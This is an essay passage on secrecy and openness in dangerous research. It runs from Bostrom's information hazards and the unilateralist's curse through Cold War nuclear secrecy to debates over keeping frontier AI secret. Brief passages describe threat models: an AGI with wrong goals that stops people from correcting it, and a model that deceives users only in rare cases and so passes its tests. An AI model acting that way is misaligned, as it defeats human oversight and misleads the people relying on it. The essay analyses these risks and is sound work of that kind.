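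- A template hazard comes from an example that others can copy. Bostrom mentions bad role models and a firm's way of organising itself. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which recruited scientists and made nerve gas, would be a more alarming case.

Data are the easiest of these to withhold. Measuring carbon's absorption of neutrons took skill and equipment, so keeping the result out of print could make a difference. Turner's paper contained an idea, which was harder to withhold because any good nuclear physicist might have had it that year. Sometimes the idea is only that something can be done, and after Hiroshima nobody could hide that an atomic bomb was possible.

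Attention hazards are a problem for censors, because an enemy who notices that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb. The same problem arose in 2011, when a US advisory board asked two journals to leave details out of papers on bird flu, and the request drew wide attention to the papers.

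Bostrom thought the benefits of information are so large that the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it, and he did not conclude that secrecy is usually right.

### Why one reader may be enough

Bostrom (2019) gave the more frightening version of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

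In his main example, he imagines that Szilard had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Few other physicists would stop publishing unless Szilard told them why they should, and telling them would spread the secret. Even if the government banned nuclear physics, the expelled students would guess at the reason, and some would work it out.

Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world becomes far better at policing and international cooperation. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He calls the people who would cause such destruction even if they would suffer greatly for it the "apocalyptic residual",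 and finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million, or over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

The core case for withholding, which draws on both papers, goes like this:

1. Publication is irreversible. The holder of a secret can still release it next year, but nobody can recall a published recipe.
2. For some technologies one malicious reader is enough, so the good intentions of nearly everyone else give no protection.
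3. The people who would be harmed never agreed to the risk, while the scientist who publishes gets the credit.
4. A person who is unsure whether such information is safe should therefore withhold it.

The point about irreversibility is strong, but waiting can also do irreversible harm. If a paper would have led to a vaccine a year earlier, releasing it later doesn't help the people who died in the meantime, and they never consented to the secrecy. One malicious reader is enough only where the information is most of what an attacker needs. That is far from true of nuclear weapons, which require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but closer to true of a flaw in widely used software and perhaps of some pathogens.

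Bostrom called censorship "at best a stopgap", because other people will rediscover the information. His general solution was much more surveillance and much stronger global governance. He also estimated that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would cause mass destruction if they could, would reduce the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5 or 10 per cent, since very few users of the worst technologies would be enough to cause a catastrophe. By the same reasoning, halving the number of people who learn a dangerous secret would not reduce the risk much.

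Secrecy can delay the development of a weapon. Bostrom thinks even a short delay may be worthwhile if researchers use it to develop defences. How long secrecy delays a weapon in practice is a separate question of fact.

### The most optimistic holder decides

Suppose four laboratories independently discover how to make a virus more infectious. Publishing the method would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1 on some scale. Each laboratory honestly estimates that value, but with a random error whose standard deviation (its typical size) is 1. The estimates might be −1.8, −1.1, −0.6 and +0.2. Only the fourth laboratory publishes, because only its estimate is positive, and the method becomes public even though the other three judged that it should stay secret.

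A single laboratory would make this mistake about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that four laboratories all avoid it is 0.84 to the fourth power, or about 50 per cent. With ten laboratories, at least one publishes about 82 per cent of the time. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this effect in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* and pointed out that it can arise without selfishness or bias, as it does in this example, where every laboratory wants what is best for the world.

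Their remedy is for each holder to become less willing to act alone. The holders could pool their evidence or take a majority vote. If they cannot communicate, each can require a higher estimate of the value of publishing before going ahead. In one version of the model, where the initiative is as likely to be good as bad, four holders do best if each acts only on an estimate above 1 rather than above 0. Fermi did something similar when he deferred to the majority at Columbia, but the vote did not bind Joliot.

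The numbers depend on the errors being independent. Physicists who have similar training and read the same journals will often make the same mistakes, in which case each additional person with the knowledge adds less risk. Bostrom and colleagues also concede that history may contain many valuable unilateral acts. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, though most people with access to them presumably thought that doing so would be wrong. An online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, argues that such acts have usually been for the best.

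The 2016 paper acknowledges that the same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If publication would do good (+1) and any of four reviewers can block it, at least one will wrongly do so about half the time. American classification often works this way, since a single classified word can hold back a whole document. Scientists who can each publish alone therefore have reason to be cautious, but the curse is also a reason to expect too much secrecy wherever several officials must all agree to a release.

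### Locking down AI research

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for secrecy in AI in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published in June 2024. He wanted AI companies to protect their models' weights and their "algorithmic secrets", the methods that make training more efficient. He thought protecting the methods was more urgent, because companies were then developing the crucial ones and a thief could gain as much from them as from a computing cluster ten or more times larger. He expected key breakthroughs to leak to China within one or two years. His remedies included isolated data centres, strict vetting and secure workplaces of the kind used for classified work, with help from the government. He cited the secret of carbon as a precedent.

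Aschenbrenner's argument differs from Bostrom's in that he feared a rival state would learn the methods. He wanted an American lead partly to give developers time to make advanced AI safe. A state with thousands of good engineers can rediscover methods that a lone terrorist could not, so his argument depends much more than Bostrom's on how long secrecy delays a capable rival.

This view also depends on companies being able to keep secrets from spies. Rodriguez, in an interview with the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, reports that security experts at major AI companies tell him, "Of course we're probably penetrated by the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] already". If they are right, AI companies need far better security, as Aschenbrenner said. Until then, their secrecy may resemble that of Venona's later years, when Moscow knew the secret but the American public did not.

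Other proposals would make the law treat AI more like nuclear weapon designs. In a March 2024 report commissioned by the State Department, the consultancy Gladstone AI urged the government to consider making it a crime to publish the weights of powerful models. Like the law on Restricted Data, such a ban would apply even to people who had never worked for the government or signed a secrecy agreement.

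The most widely repeated story about classifying AI comes from the investor Marc Andreessen, who opposes the idea. In December 2024 he told Bari Weiss of The Free Press about meeting Biden administration officials that May. He said they planned to let two or three large companies run AI under government control. By his account, when he objected that nobody could restrict mathematics that was already public, they replied that the government had classified whole branches of physics in the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI. In a later interview, quoted by Mind Matters, he gave their words as "We classified entire areas of physics during the Cold War".

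Andreessen did not name the officials, and TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was 'very scared' after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) noted that nobody knew how the others in the room remembered it. Ben Buchanan, Biden's former AI adviser, heard part of the account on *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025), an episode of Ezra Klein's podcast. He said he had met Andreessen once and talked with him about start-ups and competition. He also said the administration's record showed it wanted a competitive industry, and pointed to a 2024 government report that found no evidence yet to justify restricting models with public weights. But the clip Klein played left out the remark about physics, so Buchanan neither confirmed nor denied it.

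In March 2026 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, called Andreessen's account "True", according to the advocacy group MRC Free Speech America (2026). This adds little support for the account, because Sacks was not in the administration he was describing.

An official may well have said something like this in an argument, but the story is weak evidence of a plan. Its history is also imprecise. University physicists published nuclear physics research throughout the Cold War in areas that the Atomic Energy Act did not cover.

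Andreessen had attacked the comparison with nuclear weapons before. Fortune (2024) reported that his apparent call in March 2024 for the government to intervene in AI development was mocking OpenAI's turn towards secrecy and people he called "AI authoritarians". His challenge was fair, because if AI secrets really are like nuclear secrets, it is odd to leave them with a few start-ups.

By April 2026 Anthropic was withholding a whole model, Mythos, from all but selected companies and organisations because the model could find and exploit weaknesses in software, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The White House then opposed wider access on security grounds, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Sacks had earlier dismissed such fears as the product of a "doomer industrial complex".

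### Where the argument stops, and who decides

The main objection to this view is that it sets no clear limit on what should be withheld. Almost any research in biology or computing could help someone do harm, and if the potential harm is large enough, even a tiny probability of it seems to justify secrecy. Bostrom's defenders, including a commenter on the critical essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, reply that he presented the case for surveillance as only as strong as the probability that his vulnerable world hypothesis is true.

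That is a fair reading, but nobody knows the probability that a paper will lead to catastrophe. If a paper has a one in a million chance of leading to a billion deaths, the expected number of deaths is a thousand. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected number is one. No one can tell which probability is closer to the truth, yet the decision to publish may depend on it.

In 1940, physicists restricted publication in one field, during wartime, and had other physicists read each paper and clear the harmless ones. They did not need to estimate the chance of catastrophe to do this. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and credit for their authors' public spirit, and they did appear after the war. Proposals for AI secrecy seldom include an end date or a promise to publish, and would be easier to defend if they did.

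The other part of the objection is that the people who hold secrets also judge whether their own secrecy is justified. Bostrom accepted that policies restricting information have "often served special interests". He also noted that scholars are likely to favour their own field, and suggested that a society wanting to steer research should bring in outsiders.

In 1939 physicists mostly had an interest in publishing, because they made their names by being first. Szilard even suggested paying young researchers extra to keep quiet. Physicists who hid their results gave up a chance at recognition, so their fear was probably real.

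AI companies often gain from secrecy, because a training method that rivals don't know is worth money. In 2023, when OpenAI declined to describe how it had built GPT-4, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, cited both competition and safety, and said competition was the more important reason for the time being. A company's silence about its methods is therefore poor evidence that they are dangerous. Anthropic's decision on Mythos is somewhat better evidence, because the company gave up sales to most of its customers, although limiting a model to a select few users is also good advertising.

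## The view that open disclosure is safer

Leo Szilard, who spent much of 1939 asking physicists to hide their results, was warning the US government by 1945 not to rely on secrecy. He sat on a committee of scientists from the bomb project who thought it "foolish to hope" that hiding their discoveries could protect the country for more than a few years. In 1939 he had worried that Hitler would get a bomb first, but by June 1945 Germany had surrendered and he was worried about an arms race with the Soviet Union.

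People who think openness is safer mainly argue that secrecy can push rivals into an arms race, hide mistakes from people who would have caught them, give power to the few who know, and stop everyone else from judging a risk that they bear. These reasons call for different disclosures. An inspector who wants to prevent an arms race needs to see factories, and a citizen who wants to judge a risk needs to know how large it is, but neither needs a blueprint.

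### Bohr's open world

Niels Bohr had gone along with Szilard's 1939 plan without expecting it to work. He escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943, learned about the bomb project in England, and in July 1944 wrote a memorandum for President Roosevelt, who met him the next month. The memorandum's political argument appears in Bohr's *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950).

Bohr thought the American lead would be short, because the project had turned out far smaller than expected and researchers kept finding easier ways to make the explosive materials. Other countries would follow, and each would have to guess what the others were doing. In his view, only an agreement could prevent this "competition prepared in secrecy", but no government could rely on an agreement it couldn't check. So every country would have to open up its research and industry, including its military preparations, and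 get a guarantee of common security in return.

He wanted the United States and Britain to approach the Soviet Union early, while it was still an ally and the bomb was unfinished. In March 1945 he added that a late approach might look like an attempt at coercion. He also thought inspection would be practical, because making the materials took a very distinctive industrial effort.

Roosevelt and Winston Churchill rejected Bohr's idea in September 1944 and ordered enquiries to make sure he was not leaking anything to the Russians. In 1948 Bohr tried again with Secretary of State George Marshall, proposing that the United States offer openness "on a mutual basis". He published his open letter on 9 June 1950, and the Korean War began sixteen days later.

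Szilard's committee had reached a similar conclusion inside the project. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) pointed out that Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts of nuclear power by 1940 and that the project's own scientists would scatter to universities after the war. The committee also thought that the Soviet Union, with a fifth of the world's land, was bound to have uranium. They guessed that rivals would need three or four years to catch up with America. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, close to that estimate, although Soviet spies had helped.

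The committee also thought other countries would find it hard to trust a nation that had secretly built the bomb, suddenly used it, and then asked everyone to give it up. The scientists preferred to reveal the bomb through a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations.

If an agreement looked unlikely, however, the Franck Report advised that the United States should probably delay even a demonstration, so that other countries would join the race late and have to guess whether a bomb could work. The report therefore supports openness as a way to reach an agreement, but comes close to recommending more secrecy if none can be reached. The army stamped the report Secret and inked out some of its sentences.

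Bohr and the Chicago scientists predicted the arms race correctly, but that does not show that secrecy caused it. Stalin knew about the bomb from his spies well before Hiroshima, and a friendly briefing in 1944 might not have stopped him wanting one. Their stronger arguments were that the American lead would be brief and that governments cannot enforce a ban on weapons they cannot see.

### Mistakes that outsiders catch

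The best-known rule against relying on secrecy comes from the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs. His *La cryptographie militaire* (1883) listed six requirements for a military cipher. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not depend on secrecy, and no harm should result if the enemy obtains it. Only the key has to stay secret, and users can change it whenever they like.

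His main reason was the risk of theft, because if hundreds of officers carry a secret code book, the enemy may capture a copy in any battle. He wanted the army to adopt only a method that military schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries were welcome to copy.

Kerckhoffs thought that neglect of codebreaking had left people with foolish ideas about which ciphers were safe. French professors were recommending systems that a moderately experienced codebreaker could solve in under an hour. During the Russo-Turkish War, he wrote, a coded dispatch reached the war ministry on a Sunday when the official who handled such messages was away. The minister asked his son, a staff officer, to try it without the key, and he solved it in a few hours. Kerckhoffs did not think that publicising such weaknesses made him a bad citizen, since France's enemies could exploit them anyway.

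Kerckhoffs's principle tells designers to assume that the enemy knows the method, not to publish it, though modern cryptographers usually publish theirs so that other experts can attack them. The principle also depends on having a key that people can replace. A bomb design has no key, and nobody can change it after it leaks. For AI, the principle is a good reason to build safeguards that still work when attackers understand them, but a weak reason to release a model's weights.

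Scientists make a broader version of the argument, that people outside a project notice errors its members miss. This does not clearly favour openness about a dangerous technology, because outsiders who can make the technology safer can often make it more powerful too. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), suggests that safety might gain more. Developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because they get more objective feedback about whether a system works. A programmer finds out the same day that a model writes bad code, but a model that would deceive its users only in some rare situation may pass every test its developer thought of.

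### Power and consent

Moynihan warned in *Secrecy*, the historical appendix to his commission's report, that secrecy "can confer a form of power without responsibility". That power is usually limited because those who share a secret need the cooperation of many people who don't know it. Advanced AI might remove that limit by doing those people's work.

Daniel Kokotajlo argued that open disclosure is safer in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guessed that companies typically announced a major new capability three to nine months after it first existed. He expected them to hide AGI for longer, for fear of a public backlash, competitors and a shutdown, while using it to speed up their own research.

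A few dozen employees would then have to work out whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks this group would probably trust an AI that had the wrong goals. That mistake would be worse than most because a sufficiently capable AI could stop people from noticing and correcting it.

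If the group were right about the AI, a handful of people would control a system that could help them take over the US government. Kokotajlo does not assume they would be villains. They might start by asking the AI how to avoid a trial for risks they had taken.

He used to oppose openness because he thought announcements would make rivals race harder. He now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will learn the important facts by spying. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, which kept its work from Congress but not from Stalin. The comparison is weaker for rival American companies, which have no spy service and might learn a good deal from an announcement.

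Kokotajlo proposes that once a company's models reach agreed benchmark scores, it should publish its best internal results and let at least ten thousand outside researchers use, under heavy monitoring, every model it uses internally. It should also publish a "safety case", a document explaining why it believes it is not endangering the public, and let its employees criticise the document on social media without asking permission. The weights would stay closed so that terrorists could not run the models themselves. Kokotajlo is less confident in these measures than in the argument behind them, and trusting so many people with a dangerous model is risky even under monitoring.

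One of Kokotajlo's examples mainly concerns consent. Before the first atomic test, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, did some calculations and concluded that it would not. They were right, so outsiders had no error to catch, and the physicists were not trying to seize power. But everyone on Earth bore the risk, and hardly anyone knew about it. Kokotajlo expects similar arguments inside an AGI project, "with fewer calculations and more speculation".

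Franck and colleagues were uneasy about being among the few people who knew of a grave danger to everyone else. In *Security Classification of Information*, Quist writes that secrecy and openness conflict most sharply where citizens want an informed say in national security decisions.

Consent is also an argument for withholding information. A developer can partly satisfy both sides by disclosing how dangerous a technology is but not how to make it. This is easier for some risks than others. The Manhattan Project physicists could have published the odds that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere without helping anyone build one, but convincing evidence that a model can help make a pathogen may reveal part of how to make it.

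### What an AI developer can be open about

Bostrom pointed out that there are several kinds of openness, and that a developer can choose more of one and less of another. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) likewise asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed. The table gives Bostrom's verdict on each kind.

| What the developer discloses | Main benefit | Main danger | Verdict in 2017 |
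|---|---|---|---|
| Safety methods and risks | Other developers can use the methods, and outsiders can improve them | May reveal other technical secrets | Good, unless it reveals too much else |
| Goals and governance | Rivals and the public can judge whose interests the project serves | Few | Generally welcome |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Society can prepare, and governments know when to step in | May intensify a race | Mixed |
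| Science and source code | Benefits spread faster, and a monopoly is less likely | A closer race, with less time for safety work | Mostly helpful early on, possibly dangerous close to advanced AI |

The danger in the last row is that a developer loses the chance to pause. Suppose a developer has a working system but needs six more months to make it safe. With a two-year lead, it can take the six months. If its rivals have the same code and are only weeks behind, stopping means handing the lead to whichever rival is least careful. Bostrom thought this was a serious drawback, and it is the main reason he was more doubtful about sharing code than about sharing safety methods.

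He did not treat model weights as a separate kind, but they have since become the most disputed one. Anyone can download and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Elon Musk made an early case for this kind of access in 2015, when he was helping to found OpenAI. He said the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI", so that no small group could have it alone. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued in 2024 that open models would be safer because more people could examine them, and that keeping models closed would not stop foreign spies from stealing them.

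Bostrom agreed that openness makes a monopoly less likely, but he argued that if everyone has the same software, the advantage goes to whoever has the most computing power. The owner of a large data centre can run far more copies of a released model than a student can. Bostrom was also not reassured by the idea that many separate AIs might keep one another in check, because copies of one model may all share the same flaw.

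Promises of openness are also easy to withdraw. In January 2016, weeks after OpenAI's launch, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that the company should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI. Musk replied "Yup", according to emails that OpenAI published in 2024. Zuckerberg wrote in 2025 that Meta would need to be careful about which models it released. Bostrom had already pointed out that a developer's promise to share is not credible if the developer can stop sharing at the critical moment.

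Open weights don't guarantee openness about risk. A company can release a model's weights and publish almost nothing about its training data or its tests for dangerous capabilities. Kokotajlo prefers that a company keep its weights private and publish its test results at length. The public would then gain little of the independence that Musk had in mind, but would learn much more about the dangers it faces.

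### Edward Teller against secrecy

Some hawks have favoured openness, and Edward Teller is the best example. He helped Szilard press Enrico Fermi to withhold results in 1939 and later campaigned for the hydrogen bomb, yet he spent much of the Cold War arguing that the United States kept far too many secrets.

In 1963 Edward Teller told an audience at Harvard that the United States should "unilaterally abandon secrecy" about technical matters, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Teller Asks Release of Secrets by U.S.* He would have kept detailed blueprints and the deployment of weapons secret, but disclosed the principles by which even the most advanced weapons worked.

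Teller then served on a Pentagon task force with several other leading defence scientists. The task force concluded that the government could cut classified technical information by perhaps 90 per cent (Defense Science Board, 1970). It also thought officials should not count on keeping vital information secret for more than a year. Some members favoured complete openness, even if no other country followed, but the group agreed that this was not practical at the time.

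By 1972 Teller wanted the United States to begin its next arms talks by announcing that it would open all its secrets to the world. He admitted to reporters that this was in one sense "a dirty trick", because he believed the Russians were ahead in nuclear weapons and had more to reveal (NZPA-Reuter, *Plea for end to nuclear secrets*). Ten years later, in Reason's *The Secrecy Charade*, he proposed that nearly all classified material become public automatically after one year. Any exception would need a presidential order, and the government would severely punish leaks of the remaining secrets.

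Bohr wanted openness to end the competition with the Soviet Union, whereas Teller wanted it largely to help the United States win. Teller thought the Soviets already knew most American secrets, that good American scientists avoided secret work, and that voters would support missile defences if allowed to learn how they worked. By his own account, he suggested in a 1969 television debate that the government declassify more about missile defence so the public could judge it. His opponent Richard Goodwin, a liberal and former speechwriter for President Kennedy, replied that Americans already knew all they needed to know.

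The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz (1989) turned this line of thought into a general theory. He called openness a weapon and judged its strength by how much it improves a society's chances of survival, after subtracting whatever the society's adversaries learn. This is the right comparison, but he offered little evidence about how large the benefit or the loss would be.

### If rivals stay closed

A government that publishes its work while a rival hides its own may give away an advantage and get nothing back. Bohr answered that even a rejected offer would help, because a government's refusal would be "a confession of lack of confidence in the strength of their own cause". This seems optimistic about Stalin, who did not depend on winning an open argument. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1964 that Bohr knew an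 open world would be out of character for the Soviet Union, which was why he had wanted to consult its leaders so early. Bohr's open letter did not appear in Russian until 1985, according to Suvorov (1985), in *On the publication of Niels Bohr's "Open Letter to the United Nations"*.

The Soviet Union sometimes disclosed its research. Teller (1973), in *Kicking the Secrecy Habit*, recalled that the physicist Igor Kurchatov had revealed part of the Soviet research on fusion power, and that the United States opened up its own in 1958. By 1973 the most promising reactor design, the tokamak, was Russian. But fusion power research had much less military value than weapon designs.

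Soviet weapons programmes took longer to open. At the Open World Conference (2025), the physicist Frank von Hippel described how Mikhail Gorbachev's adviser Evgeny Velikhov opened parts of the nuclear weapons and missile-defence programmes to foreign scrutiny between 1986 and 1989. In both cases the Soviet side moved first. These cases show that a closed state can become more open, but they provide little evidence about whether an American offer would have persuaded the Soviet Union to do so.

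Reciprocity matters most when disclosure is meant to prevent an arms race. A cryptographer who publishes a cipher gets corrections whether or not foreign cryptographers publish theirs. American citizens also have a claim to know what risks American companies are imposing on them, whatever China does, although a large enough gain to China could outweigh that claim. Kokotajlo argues, however, that safety cases and lists of capabilities would mostly tell the Chinese government things it already knows or could not use to speed up its own work.

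The other worry is that there may be no defence against what people learn. The Franck committee accepted this about nuclear weapons. It wanted inspectors to ration uranium ore or account for every pound of it, and did not propose publishing a bomb design. Time's *Einstein on Politics* reported in 1945 that Albert Einstein wanted to entrust the secret of the bomb to a world government, not to the United Nations or the Soviet Union. These physicists could accept openness partly because making a bomb took materials as well as knowledge, and inspectors could watch the materials.

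This argument is weaker for open-weight models, because someone who downloads the weights has the finished product and needs only computer chips to run it. Supporters of open weights have to hope that defenders will use the same models to fix weaknesses faster than attackers exploit them. That is plausible for some software, where a company can send out a repair within days, but much less plausible for a new pathogen. Scientists had the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and the first countries began mass vaccination that December.

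## The view that the rules should be public and only the details secret

Many people in the dispute over secrecy already want to publish some things and hide others. Edward Teller would have disclosed the principles of advanced weapons and kept the blueprints secret, and Daniel Kokotajlo wants AI companies to publish their test results but not their weights. A third position makes this a general principle by allowing secret details but not secret rules. Officials may hide technical facts to which a public rule applies, but not what people must do or how officials decide. In a driving theory test, for example, learners can look up the syllabus and the pass mark, but they don't see the questions until they sit the test.

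### Thompson's paradox

The political theorist Dennis Thompson set out the problem in *Democratic Secrecy*, an essay first published in 1999. Citizens should be able to judge what their government does, but with some policies "the act of evaluating defeats the policy or undermines the process" (quoted in Chinen 2009, *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions*). Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, for example, American codebreakers were reading Japanese diplomatic messages. A public debate about whether to continue would have ended the project, because Japan would have changed its codes.

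Thompson's answer was "second order publicity about first order secrecy", meaning that citizens openly decide which kinds of secrets officials may keep, and officials then keep particular secrets within those limits. Voters could approve of reading foreign governments' messages, for instance, without learning which codes the government had broken. The Moynihan Commission wanted something similar for classification, with the procedures published while the documents stayed secret.

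Thompson and Amy Gutmann had already turned the idea into a set of conditions in a 1996 book. Officials may keep the details of a policy secret, but they must disclose the policy itself and the fact that they are withholding details. Citizens must be able to decide in advance whether the policy is justified, and to review the details afterwards. Rahul Sagar, in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007), gives the example of a government that wants secret prisons. It would need public approval to have them at all, but would not have to discuss any particular one.

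Immanuel Kant had proposed a related test, under which an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if its maxim (the general rule behind it) is incompatible with publicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the test applies to the maxim and not to the action, so some actions can still be kept secret. But Kant's test is hypothetical, so an official can apply it alone and will probably decide that his own action passes. Thompson's version is harder to fake because it requires actual publicity.

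Thompson also claimed that some of the best reasons for secrecy rest on the same democratic values as the case against it. Mokrosinska (2018), in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, complains that he never makes clear which values these are, and offers her own argument. People disagree about what they need to know, so somebody has to decide where the right to know ends. If a legislature decides this in a freedom of information act, the same democratic decision creates both the right to see some records and the government's permission to withhold others. This argument is good support for secrecy that a legislature has authorised, but weaker support for American classification, which rests mostly on executive orders.

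This leaves open what should be secret and what should be public. Chinen concludes that democratic principles give only rough guidance about secrecy, and that a democracy can live with uneasy compromises. Thompson's rule is mainly about who should decide what is kept secret, and how openly they should decide it.

Technical secrets also make it harder to review the details afterwards. Jeremy Bentham, an early advocate of such reviews, thought publicity would eventually become harmless in most cases. He made an exception for defence and foreign relations, where he saw hardly any limit to how long secrecy might be needed. Since technical facts don't go out of date as war plans do, the public may have to rely almost entirely on the decision it makes about the rules in advance.

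### Shallow and deep secrets

A secret is shallow if outsiders know someone is withholding something, and deep if they don't suspect it. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele introduced this distinction in 1988 for private dealings such as contracts. Suppose an employee knows that her boss held a meeting about her performance but not what he said there. That secret is shallow, and she can at least ask about it. If she doesn't know the meeting took place, the secret is deep and she wouldn't know to ask.

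The legal scholar David Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, applied the idea to governments and replaced the two categories with a scale. Four things determine where a secret falls on it:

- How many people know that the secret exists.
- What sorts of people know. Officials from one agency tend to share the same training and aims, so adding someone from another agency makes more difference than adding a colleague.
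- How much they know, including whether they could find out the rest.
- When they learn of it, and especially whether they learn in time to influence the decision.

Pozen imagines a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. If only the agency's leaders and a few White House officials know, the secret is very deep. Telling several Justice Department lawyers makes it much shallower, even though they are few, because their main job is to enforce the law and the law forbids such killings. Telling the whole country the morning after the killing would help much less, since nobody could object in time.

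The same secret can be deep for some people and shallow for others. An invention secrecy order is shallow for the inventor and deep for a rival engineer working on the same device. Venona remained a deep secret for American voters for decades after Moscow learned of it.

A secret's depth also depends on how broadly one describes it. During the Second World War everyone assumed that the government was developing new weapons, but hardly anyone guessed that it was building an atomic bomb. The project was a shallow secret if described as weapons research and a deep one if described as nuclear research. Pozen admits that he has no general answer to this problem. Thompson faces it too, because officials can get public approval for something as vague as "weapons research" and then use that approval to do things nobody would have expected.

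Deep secrets are hard to correct because lawsuits and freedom of information requests both depend on someone who already suspects something. Pozen therefore prefers standing duties to disclose. Congress could require the executive branch to publish what types of activity it has undertaken, for what reasons, by what process and under what legal authority, but not the specific content. If even that would be dangerous, officials should tell Congress or, failing that, other agencies or, failing that, at least more people within their own agency.

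However, even a shallow secret rule can be a serious problem for those who have to obey it. Pozen doubts that so-called secret laws are usually very deep secrets, because the people who enforce them have to know about them. But a company may know that a classified standard exists and have no idea how to meet it. The unpublished US framework of 2026 for reviewing frontier AI models raises the same difficulty.

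Several legal reformers have therefore concentrated on rules. *Secret Law* (2018), an article in the Georgetown Law Journal, proposes that the full scope of secret law be public and that public rules govern its use. John Podesta, who had served on the Moynihan Commission, asked in *Too Much Secrecy Puts Our Nation at Risk* that the Justice Department's legal opinions be presumed public unless disclosure posed a genuine risk to national security. He also supported a bill, which Congress did not pass, that would have barred presidents from secretly changing or revoking published executive orders.

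### Tall fences around narrow areas

American scientists reached a similar position while arguing about Soviet spying. In 1982 the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet Union was getting military technology from American universities and open conferences. That August, objections from the Defense Department led authors to withdraw more than 100 papers from an engineering meeting in San Diego. The National Academy of Sciences had already set up a panel on the subject under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The panel published its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, in September.

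The Corson panel heard classified briefings and concluded that a great deal of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that very little of it had come from universities or open scientific communication. It contrasted "security by secrecy" with "security by accomplishment", which meant staying ahead of rivals by doing better research. The panel argued that secrecy would slow American researchers too, because they learned from the same papers and conferences. Where the government did need secrecy, the panel recommended "tall fences around narrow areas", which meant guarding a few things strictly and leaving the rest open.

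The panel thought a small amount of research fell in a grey area, too sensitive to leave entirely open but not sensitive enough to classify. It would have allowed limited controls only if a technology met all four of these conditions:

- The technology was developing quickly, with little time between basic science and application.
- It had direct military uses, or had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques.
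- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States was the only source of the information, or the other sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. A method for training AI models might meet the other three, with China in place of the Soviet Union, but it would fail the fourth as soon as a Chinese laboratory published something equivalent. Even for grey-area research, the panel proposed little more than barring some foreign visitors and giving the funding agency 60 days to request changes to a paper, which the university would still have the right to publish.

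National Security Decision Directive 189, which Ronald Reagan signed in September 1985, dropped the grey area between classified and unrestricted research. It defined fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, excluding a company's proprietary research and the design and production of goods. If the federal government pays for fundamental research at a university or laboratory, it must either classify the results or leave them unrestricted, unless a statute imposes other restrictions.

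This is a public rule in Thompson's sense. A physicist can read it before she accepts a grant, even though she can't read the classified work of the laboratory next door. It also discourages informal restrictions, because officials have to classify what they want to control. The drawback is that they have few options between classifying research and leaving it unrestricted. When the US advisory board was worried about the bird flu papers in 2011, it could only ask the journals to leave out details.

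Directive 189 appears to still be in effect in 2026, as no president is known to have withdrawn it, but its explicit reaffirmations are old. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, wrote in November 2001 that it would remain in effect while the administration reviewed its export controls, and the Defense Department restated the policy in 2010. Because it is a presidential policy rather than a statute, a president could end it without asking Congress.

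The directive covers little of the work on frontier AI models. The companies that build them mostly pay for their own research and keep the results proprietary, so they are free to hide harmless findings or to publish dangerous ones. A rule about government-funded papers also gives little guidance on a finished system that millions of people want to use.

### Using a system without receiving it

In *Structured access* (2022), the AI researcher Toby Shevlane proposed a way for developers to let people use or study an AI system under conditions, without handing it over. The developer usually runs the model on its own computers. A customer sends a question over the internet and gets an answer back, but never receives the model's weights.

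Shevlane mainly argues that AI software is a tool as well as information. A scientific paper on how to modify a virus gives a vaccine maker and a terrorist the same knowledge, and its author can't control what either does with it. Publishing only the harmless part of a method is also hard, because the same knowledge can often be used for good or harm. But a developer that runs a model on its own computers can serve the vaccine maker and refuse the terrorist, if it can tell them apart.

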